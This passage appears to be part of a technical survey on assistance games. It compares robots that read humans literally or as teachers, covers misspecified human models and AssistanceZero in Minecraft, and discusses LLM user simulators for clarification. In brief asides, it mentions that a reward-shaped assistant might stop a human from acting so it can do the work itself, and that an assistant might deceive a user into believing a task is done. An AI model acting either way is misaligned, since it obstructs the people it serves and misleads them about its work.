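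Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) offer a reason for this in a formal model of people with limited mental resources. Such people often do best by keeping track of which facts another person also knows, instead of representing what that person believes. Even the more sophisticated agents in their simulations represented beliefs only when they had to. In a CIRL game, a human who thinks this way might notice that the robot hasn't yet learned which meal she wants, but miss that it has become confident of the wrong one.

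The pilot could not have revealed such a failure because the robot responded only once, after the participant's first move, and she then had one move left and no further chance to teach. A test of whether people track a robot's belief would need a longer task in which the robot sometimes misunderstands partway through and its actions show the misunderstanding. The test would then have to compare what people do next with what they do when the robot has understood.

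## Choosing whether the robot should read people literally or as teachers

Some people teach when they know someone is learning from them, while others behave much like literal humans even when asked to teach. A designer must choose how the robot will interpret its user before knowing which kind of user it will have, so either choice could be wrong.

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two possible mistakes with a robot that may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the pavement or the grass, while a teaching human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts undecided and sees the human take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes she is acting literally, lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers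 it to zero. The pragmatic robot has concluded too much if she was in fact acting literally, and the literal robot has concluded too little if she was teaching.

### Which mistake is worse

Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the teaching human, R₀ and R₁ the literal and the pragmatic robot, and U(H, R) the payoff that a pair earns on average. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a common payoff,

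U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the teaching human, so she does at least as well with it as with the literal robot.
2. The teaching human chose her policy to improve on the literal one when paired with the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with her as with the literal human.
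3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so she does at least as well with it as with the pragmatic robot.

It follows that a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. This holds whether performance is measured by reward or by the accuracy of the robot's inference. The human can make any mistakes, provided that, with a literal robot, her teaching does no worse than literal behaviour would. Each robot, however, must know exactly how the human it expects behaves and respond optimally.

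The theorem gives no probability for either mismatch. It also compares pairs with different humans, and a designer can choose only the robot. What matters to the designer is how much the pragmatic robot gains if the user teaches, G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀), and how much it loses if she doesn't, L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁). If she teaches with probability p, the pragmatic robot is the better choice when

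p > L / (G + L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, but the theorem doesn't establish which is larger. A designer who cares only about the worst case should still choose the literal robot, because its worst payoff, U(H₀, R₀), is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's.

The block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how much the answer can vary. Two blocks remain, one for each player, and the human wants either a wide shape or a tall one. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is 0.2, the average rewards are:

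| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Here G and L are both 0.4, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of users teach. If the initial belief is 0.1, more than 78% have to teach, and if it is 0.3, just over 14% is enough. The choice matters only when the difference in belief changes what the robot does. If the initial belief is above 1/3, the two robots place their blocks identically. They also act identically in the paperclips game, and in the grass example they would make the same guess with different confidence.

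### Both robots on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from about 60 people in their experiment with coloured tiles. After watching a demonstration, each robot picked what it considered the most probable of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours. The pairs ranked as follows, from most to least accurate:

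1. literal robot, people who were trying to teach;
2. pragmatic robot, people who were trying to teach;
3. literal robot, people who were just doing the task;
4. pragmatic robot, people who were just doing the task.

Of the two mismatches, the literal robot with people who were trying to teach did significantly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were not, as the theorem predicts. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, which is the reverse of the expected order, though this difference was not significant. On these data, a designer would have no reason to choose the pragmatic robot for either group.

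When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the models exactly, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers, as expected. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the teaching model, possibly because some of them were behaving literally. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the roughly 30 people who were trying to teach (95% confidence interval about 52% to 83%).

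In a simulation where 70% of humans taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. A second simulation let each person switch between the two policies from one move to the next, and it showed that differences between people reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than inconsistency within a person did. When everyone taught on half of their moves, the proportion that best fitted the group as a whole, the robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person used the proportion that best fitted one real participant, it was right 90% of the time.

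This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the pragmatic robot more, perhaps because it learns from what people leave out. If someone shows that orange and purple are safe but skips blue because it is out of the way, a robot that expects a thorough teacher will suspect that blue is dangerous. The participants were also preparing their demonstrations for another person, not for either robot.

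### A model that predicts better and infers worse

An obvious remedy is to give the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people. The mixture of literal and teaching behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but the pragmatic robot was no more accurate when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations. There are two goals, A and B, which the robot considers equally likely, and three actions. Two models give the probability of each action for each goal:

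| Goal | Action | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | Middle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Middle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | Right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed actions. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times Model 2's score of (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008.

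To score them on inference, multiply the probabilities they give to the true goals. Left and right identify the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three middle actions matter. Model 1 gives each goal probability 1/2 after a middle action, for a score of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. The true goal was A once and B twice, so its score is (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers the goals better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the comparison.)

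The example proves that the reversal is possible, but it depends on a mismatched prior. The robot considered the goals equally likely, but B was the goal in six of the nine cases. Model 1 matches the observed action frequencies exactly, yet it does worse at inference because Model 2's error happens to offset the mismatch in the prior. With a prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 scores 0.128.

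Reversals can also happen when the prior is right, if both models are wrong. Inference depends only on how much likelier an action is under one goal than another, so a model can badly misjudge how often people pause without harming the inference if pausing is equally common under every goal. But a model that predicts almost every move well can still fail if its few errors are about the moves that distinguish the goals.

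### How wrong the model can be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) later examined how far errors in the human model carry over into the inferred reward, and proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, a kind of error that is unlikely to arise by accident.

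The optimistic result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred θ is then at most

(2/c) · D

where D is the average KL divergence between the human's real choices and the model's in the states she visits, and c measures how strong the concavity is. Halving the model's error halves the bound. A Boltzmann-rational teacher in the paperclips game meets the condition, because with the robot's replies fixed, the value of each of her actions is linear in θ.

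To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. As the robot's model of the player moved step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation policy, its estimate of where the player wanted to land kept improving. This result should be weighed against the nine-observation example. But the players weren't trying to teach, and every model tested blended near-perfect play with the correct model. The experiment therefore didn't test the different error of expecting a kind of teaching that people don't do.

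Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the standard models, including the Boltzmann-rational one. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the human's discount factor, or about how she expects the world to respond to her actions, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. For discounting, this is because a reward can include a bonus for entering each state and a penalty for leaving it that cancel out exactly at one discount factor. Such additions don't affect her behaviour, however large they are, so the robot can't detect them. At a slightly different discount factor they no longer cancel, and the remainder can outweigh the real reward.

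Hong and colleagues, by contrast, can bound the harm from a wrong discount factor because they assume that the data determine a single θ, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. A CIRL game with a short list of recipes is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, since its designer has already excluded the strange reward functions. A robot that learns a flexible reward function from scratch is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate leave settings with several agents to future work, so their theorems don't cover a human who teaches.

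Two other studies examine which errors do the most damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the biases did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options the human had. In the most extreme case, the robot takes her choice to be the worst option available and updates towards the opposite of what she wants. Some errors are much less harmful than others, so a designer can deliberately favour those.

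A pragmatic robot is especially likely to misread a person when it is wrong about which actions she can take. Suppose that the user in the block game wants the tall shape but can't reach the top of the stack, so she places her block at the side. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, a literal robot still builds the tall one. A pragmatic robot assumes that she could have placed the block on top, so it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape and builds that.

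### Four simulated humans, four robots

Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of human with both kinds of robot in the cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes. They also varied whether the human was perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, and which of these the robot expected. The table gives the proportion of games in which the pair made the right meal.

| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes | Average |
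|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no mistakes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| Teaching, makes mistakes | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| Literal, no mistakes | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Literal, makes mistakes | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |

Success depends mainly on whether the human teaches. Three of the four robots have almost the same average success, between 0.76 and 0.77. A literal robot that expects no mistakes always succeeds with a perfect teacher, so a pragmatic robot can't do better in that case. With that literal robot, replacing a perfect literal human with a perfect teacher raises success from 0.698 to 1, which is a bigger improvement than any change of robot makes with the same human. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that helping people teach may be better than making robots more pragmatic, perhaps by building simpler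 robots that people can understand.

With a perfect literal human, the pragmatic robot that expects no mistakes scores 0.743 and the literal robot scores 0.698, even though the literal robot should be her best partner according to the theorem. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the gap could be due to chance. Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.46 and 0.45 for these scores, about what one would expect for individual games that either succeed or fail. An average over 100 such games would have a standard error of about 0.045, as large as the gap.

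The literal robot that expects mistakes is the exception. It fails a quarter of the time even with a perfect teacher, possibly because it treats some of her signals as errors. With a human who makes mistakes, it scores 0.217 less than its pragmatic counterpart if she teaches and 0.075 more if she is literal, so the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than about 26% of users teach. But the literal robot that expects no mistakes does about as well as the pragmatic one with both kinds of user. Whether the robot expects mistakes can therefore matter as much as whether it expects teaching.

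Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, also crossed teachers and learners, and the two mismatches came out the other way round. Both players were artificial agents in a simulated block-stacking task with 35 goals. The scores multiply the learner's accuracy at inferring the goal by its accuracy at reaching it:

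| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal and literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Literal and "pragmatic" | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Teaching and literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Teaching and "pragmatic" | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations, the literal teacher paired with the "pragmatic" learner did much better than the instructive teacher paired with the literal learner. The theorem doesn't apply here because this "pragmatic" learner is not a best response to a teaching human; it has no model of the teacher. During training, it earns extra reward whenever it can recognise the goal of its own movements, so it learns to move differently for different goals. It then interprets demonstrations by comparing them with what it would do itself, which makes it better at distinguishing goals whether or not anyone is teaching. This is evidence that a robot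 can get better at inferring goals without assuming that the human is teaching, the assumption that makes a pragmatic robot fragile.

### Steering the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by using a different standard, how much control the human has over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives her more control than a literal one, however accurate its model of her is. In the block game, she can get either shape from a pragmatic robot, however unlikely the robot initially considers it, whereas a literal robot can leave her no way to get the wide one.

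The guarantee is about the results she could achieve, whereas Milli and Dragan's theorem is about those she actually achieves. With an initial belief of 0.2 in the wide shape, a literal human wants the tall shape in 80% of games. Both placements seem equally good to her, so in half of these games she places her block at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape. It therefore fails in 40% of all games, compared with 20% for the literal robot. But she could have avoided all of the pragmatic robot's failures by choosing the other placement, while neither placement would have prevented the literal robot's failures.

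A measure of steerability should be based on the outcomes a person can bring about, not on how much the robot's behaviour varies with hers. Here the literal robot is the one that changes its reply, and each time it cancels the effect of her choice.

To test the claim with people, researchers would assign each participant a goal, sometimes the one the robot initially considers unlikely, and have them play many rounds without telling them how the robot interprets them. If the claim holds for real users, people with a pragmatic robot should soon get their goal whatever the robot initially believes, and the avoidable failures should become rarer with practice. If those failures persist, users have control only in theory. The test would also need a game in which a robot that ignores the human does badly, and a literal robot that places its early blocks to avoid the trap.

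### Inferring whether the person is teaching

Instead of settling the question in advance, a designer can treat the person's way of teaching as another hidden quantity. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the robot a joint belief about the goal θ and a teaching strategy φ:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

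In the block game, suppose the robot's belief in the wide shape is 0.2 and it considers teaching and literal behaviour equally likely. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 1/2, so it has no reason to prefer either shape. If she instead places the block on top, the probability that she is a teacher rises to 2/3, because a teacher does this in 80% of games and a literal human in 40%. If they then play a second round with a newly drawn goal and she places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.6 and it builds that shape.

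Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users who each pointed out a short screw to a robot that had to sort screws by length. Some users chose a short screw at random, while others tended to choose one close to the boundary between short and long, which is more informative. After one interaction, the robot that learned the user's strategy did no better than one that assumed a fixed mixture of both strategies, because it had no earlier behaviour to learn from. Over several interactions, it made fewer errors and approached the performance of a robot that knew each user's strategy, even when 90% of users were informative and the robot had initially assumed 50%.

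In a second simulation, with continuous strategies on a grid, the learning robot lost less reward than robots that assumed one of the two extreme strategies. Losey and O'Malley didn't include a robot with the usual literal assumption, which lies midway between the extremes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a robot gains over standard practice by learning the strategy. All the users were simulated, and most of them followed a strategy that was among the robot's hypotheses. The method kept its advantage when some actions were completely random, but real people may depart from the hypotheses more systematically. This is a concern because Milli and Dragan's mixture model failed to help with real demonstrations.

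The method also assumes that a person's strategy stays the same, but a user who learns how her robot reacts may start to teach after a few failures. Losey and O'Malley note that a robot could gradually discount old evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption of a fixed human policy and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

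### When each choice makes sense

A robot that reads people literally is the better default when users are strangers who will interact with it once or twice, when nobody has checked the teaching model against people like them, or when a confident mistake would be hard to undo. It can still benefit from users who happen to teach. Its designer should check whether there are goals that no user could convey given the robot's initial belief, since average performance can be good even when such goals exist.

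A pragmatic robot is a better choice when users know that it expects to be taught, as the participants in Malik and colleagues' pilot did, and can see its mistakes in time to adapt. It helps most when literal behaviour would not distinguish between important goals and the robot may start by assuming the wrong one. The designer also needs to know which actions the user can actually take, because the robot will treat the ones she doesn't take as evidence.

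If the same person will use the robot many times, the robot should infer her strategy rather than assume one, provided that its hypotheses include something close to what she does. In the first interaction the robot still depends on its prior, so the designer needs to estimate what share of users teach. The robot should start with the pragmatic reading only if that share exceeds L / (G + L).

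## Planning against a model of people learned from data

Choosing between a literal and a pragmatic robot means choosing between two theories of how people act. A designer could instead record people doing the task, fit a model to what they do, and compute the robot's best response to that model. This is a simpler problem than finding an equilibrium, because a fixed human policy πᴴ leaves the robot with an ordinary POMDP, in which

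P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

The robot's reward is R averaged over what the human might do. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this reduction to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The literal and pragmatic robots are also best responses to fixed policies, but those policies come from a formula rather than records of behaviour.

Recorded behaviour includes the conventions people already use, so the two players don't have to agree on a code. But the robot has to accept those conventions even if a better code exists. The mechanic's robot could do no better than five tools in six while she kept her original signals.

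### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this approach on a much larger game than those in earlier work. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. The human sees the finished house as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the current blocks and the human's actions. A player can move, place a block, break a block or wait, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment.

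The goal parameter is the whole house, which has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The houses in the game come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, so the houses have regularities an assistant can learn. Laidlaw and colleagues held out some houses for testing.

The reward is the progress that the two players make in one step:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where d is the smallest number of blocks to place or break before the house is finished. (Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.) A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. An assistant that is right with probability p therefore earns 2p − 1 on average by placing a block, so on immediate reward alone it should build only when it is more than 50% sure. It can dig out a foundation without knowing much about the house, but it needs specific information to add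 the decorations.

### Why a standard method learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many games and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The assistants easily learned to build a house they could see, but they helped very little when the house was hidden.

Their explanation is that PPO has to learn two things at once, how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction, from a very noisy reward. The reward depends partly on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training most guesses are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that building loses points, and the assistant stops building.

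Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but it also changes the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separately learns to predict and to act. The table compares the assistants over 1,000 games on unseen houses, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above.

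| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

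With AssistanceZero, the human did about a fifth less work and more of the house got built.

### Searching with predicted humans

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that predicts four things from the history of play: promising assistant actions, the expected future reward, the human's next action, and the house.

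Each simulation in the search then works as follows:

1. The search picks an assistant action that has done well so far or that the network recommends, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, asks the network how much reward to expect from there, and updates its estimates for the actions along the way.

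The program that runs the training games has access to the true house, so the network can learn to predict the house by training on correct answers instead of on points won and lost. This removes the main difficulty PPO had.

No computer could store a belief with 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The network instead gives ten probabilities for each location, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to estimate the immediate reward of placing or breaking a block, which depends on only one location. They can't represent a belief such as "the walls are either all stone or all wood". But the search runs the network again after every imagined action, so a single stone block can still change the predictions for the rest of the wall.

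In step 3, the search should value the human's action using the belief updated on that action, because she knows the goal and her action is evidence about it. Suppose the assistant believes there is a 20% chance that stone belongs at some location, and the human places stone there. Under the earlier belief, her action would look like a probable mistake. The assistant's own action reveals nothing new about the house, so the search can value it using the earlier belief, which makes the estimate less noisy.

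In a further test, an assistant whose network had no memory built nothing useful on balance (−0.6% of the house), because it could not combine evidence from earlier actions. In another, removing the search after training made no difference. The search is needed to train the network, but the trained network can choose good actions without it.

### Comparing eight models of people

The quality of a best response is limited by the quality of the human model used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. The person worked alone in half of the sessions and had help in the other half from an experienced player who couldn't see the goal. They then compared three kinds of model.

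Two *reward-based* models learned to build houses well by reinforcement learning, without any human data. One approximates the Boltzmann-rational human. Three *imitation* models learned to predict people's next action from sessions where they worked alone, sessions where they had help, or both. Three more models each combined one of the imitation models with tree search, using a method called *piKL* that looks for actions that earn a high reward while staying close to what the imitation model would do.

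The table shows results for the two reward-based models and for the imitation and piKL models trained on all sessions. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to people's actual actions, so lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with help | House built alone after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
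| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 means a probability of about five in a million. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model, the kind that much of the theory relies on, was therefore the worst predictor, and it also built much faster than people do. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search brought the pace close to that of real people and made the predictions only slightly worse.

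Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL humans generally did best, and those trained with reward-based humans did worst. An assistant trained only with near-perfect builders may learn little about interpreting ordinary ones.

### Sixteen people and their corrections

For the user study, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. The main alternative was an assistant built the way companies build language models. Its network first learned to predict the human's actions in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goal, and then to imitate the experienced helper in the recorded sessions. With a piKL human, this imitating assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced them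 to 179.

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

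This is good evidence that an assistant trained against simulated people can help real ones, even though the model came from only five people. The comparison with the imitating assistant is less informative, because that assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that companies use to train chatbots. RLHF doesn't transfer easily to a game with two players.

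Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response. In the houses it trained on, a wall usually has the same height all the way along, so one broken block is evidence about the whole row.

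The example shows that the assistant interprets people well, but her correction wasn't necessarily meant to teach it. Removing a misplaced block earns a point, so a literal human would do it even if the assistant learned nothing.

### What happened to teaching

In Laidlaw and colleagues' formal model, the human's policy does not depend on the robot's belief, although it does in the result they cite from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

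A human can convey more if her actions can depend on what she has already conveyed. Suppose she wants one of four equally likely objects, and the robot sees her make two button presses, each blue or red, before it chooses an object. The presses don't change the state. If her second press can depend on what the first conveyed, two presses can distinguish all four objects and the robot is always right. If her policy depends only on the state and her goal, the probability of pressing blue must be the same both times. The best she can do is press blue twice for one object, press red twice for another, and choose a button at random each time for a third, and the robot is then right 62.5% of the time.

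The loss is probably smaller in Minecraft, where the blocks record much of what has happened. Laidlaw and colleagues also went beyond the formal definition by giving their human models memory, because models that used earlier actions predicted people better. Such a model could in principle reproduce someone who stops explaining once her helper has understood, if people did this in the recordings.

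But the piKL human cannot work out that teaching would be worthwhile, because when she searches for good actions, she assumes that the assistant will do nothing. She gives no weight to what it might learn from her, so her search will tend to steer her away from any teaching in the data that lowered reward. If she planned this way, the human with θ = 0.49 in the paperclips game would never make one of each item to teach the assistant. Any teaching has to come from the imitation part of the model, and only nine of the sessions had a helper to teach.

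The prediction errors are weak evidence that people behaved differently with a helper. When predicting people with help, the imitation model trained on helped sessions had an error of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for the model trained on people alone. When predicting people alone, the model trained on helped sessions had the slightly higher error, 2.13 compared with 2.11. These differences are small, and people with a helper also face different situations, so the errors are not evidence of teaching in particular.

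A designer can also write cooperative communication into the human model by hand. When someone carrying boxes asks "Can you hold that door?", the listener can tell which door she means from where she is going. A robot can make the same inference if its human model plans for both players and treats an instruction as part of the joint plan. This approach again relies on a theory of how people act, this time one that assumes they speak in order to be helped.

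### Language models as the assistant and the user

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same method could train a chatbot. Messages would be the actions, and the goal parameter would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, since convincing the user that the task was done would not convince the judge.

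Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in a game with this structure. The simulated user had a summary of what a real person had wanted from a chatbot, the assistant saw only the conversation, and the judges saw both. Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator. The simulators included a language model told to play a user and the same model further trained on what real users had written.

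Next, 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose between them. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, so the training produced no improvement that users could detect. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

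*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests a reason: chatbots that play users tend to be too cooperative, sending simple, direct messages that make the assistant's job easy. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but enlarging the simulator trained on real users did. In Minecraft, the best assistants also came from human models fitted to people. The advantage of the simulator trained on real users was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where success depends less on finding out what the user wants. All of these assistants were small, with about three billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might depend less on the simulator.

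Training of this kind also needs goals that are hidden from the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) creates them by withholding parts of a complete specification. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the simulated user one interpretation of an ambiguous question. The assistant can ask which interpretation is meant, or answer several at once and let the user find the relevant part.

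An assistant can also plan its questions without any extra training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, fix a model of the user and let a language model compare two values before each turn:

- the value of asking is the expected reward of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the question and answer;
- the value of acting is the expected reward of acting now, plus whatever the assistant could gain after a correction, minus the cost of that correction.

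Suppose the assistant is 60% sure what the user means, a right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and acting immediately is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a mistake, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, acting immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking.

In a test with household tasks and hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A policy trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When given ambiguous questions, a version that sought information for its own sake answered about as accurately but asked more questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to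 compose a better answer.

All the users in these tests were language models. Human checkers agreed with the simulator's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. The simulated users only make requests, answer questions and correct mistakes. They do not plan their first request around what the assistant might misunderstand, except to the extent that a language model has picked up that habit from human writing.

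The assumption that possible goals can be listed in advance also fits conversation poorly, because people often work out what they want as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of goals grow during the conversation. The method extracts candidate goals in plain language from the dialogue and uses simulated users to judge how well each one fits. This method matched users' intent better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly.

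### Users who change

A model fitted to past behaviour describes how people acted with whatever helper they had at the time. The Minecraft recordings show people playing alone or with a human expert, and people may act differently with an AI that makes different mistakes.

People can also change because they are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn by trial and error which of several options is best for them. An assistant with a correct model of how they learned improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed they already knew their preferences and made only occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant at all. Letting the person keep control can limit the harm from a wrong model. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski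 have the assistant advise a possibly biased person instead of acting for her, so she can ignore bad advice.

The change in people's behaviour that matters most for teaching is their response to what the robot has understood. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) studies people who steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot tries to infer which object they want. When the robot shows them what it has inferred, they steer differently, and a robot that allows for this infers their goal more accurately. A model of these users needs the robot's displayed inference as an input, alongside the state and the goal. Its predictions then depend on the robot's belief, as those of the Minecraft model did not. People can provide data on how they respond to that belief because they no longer have to guess what it is.
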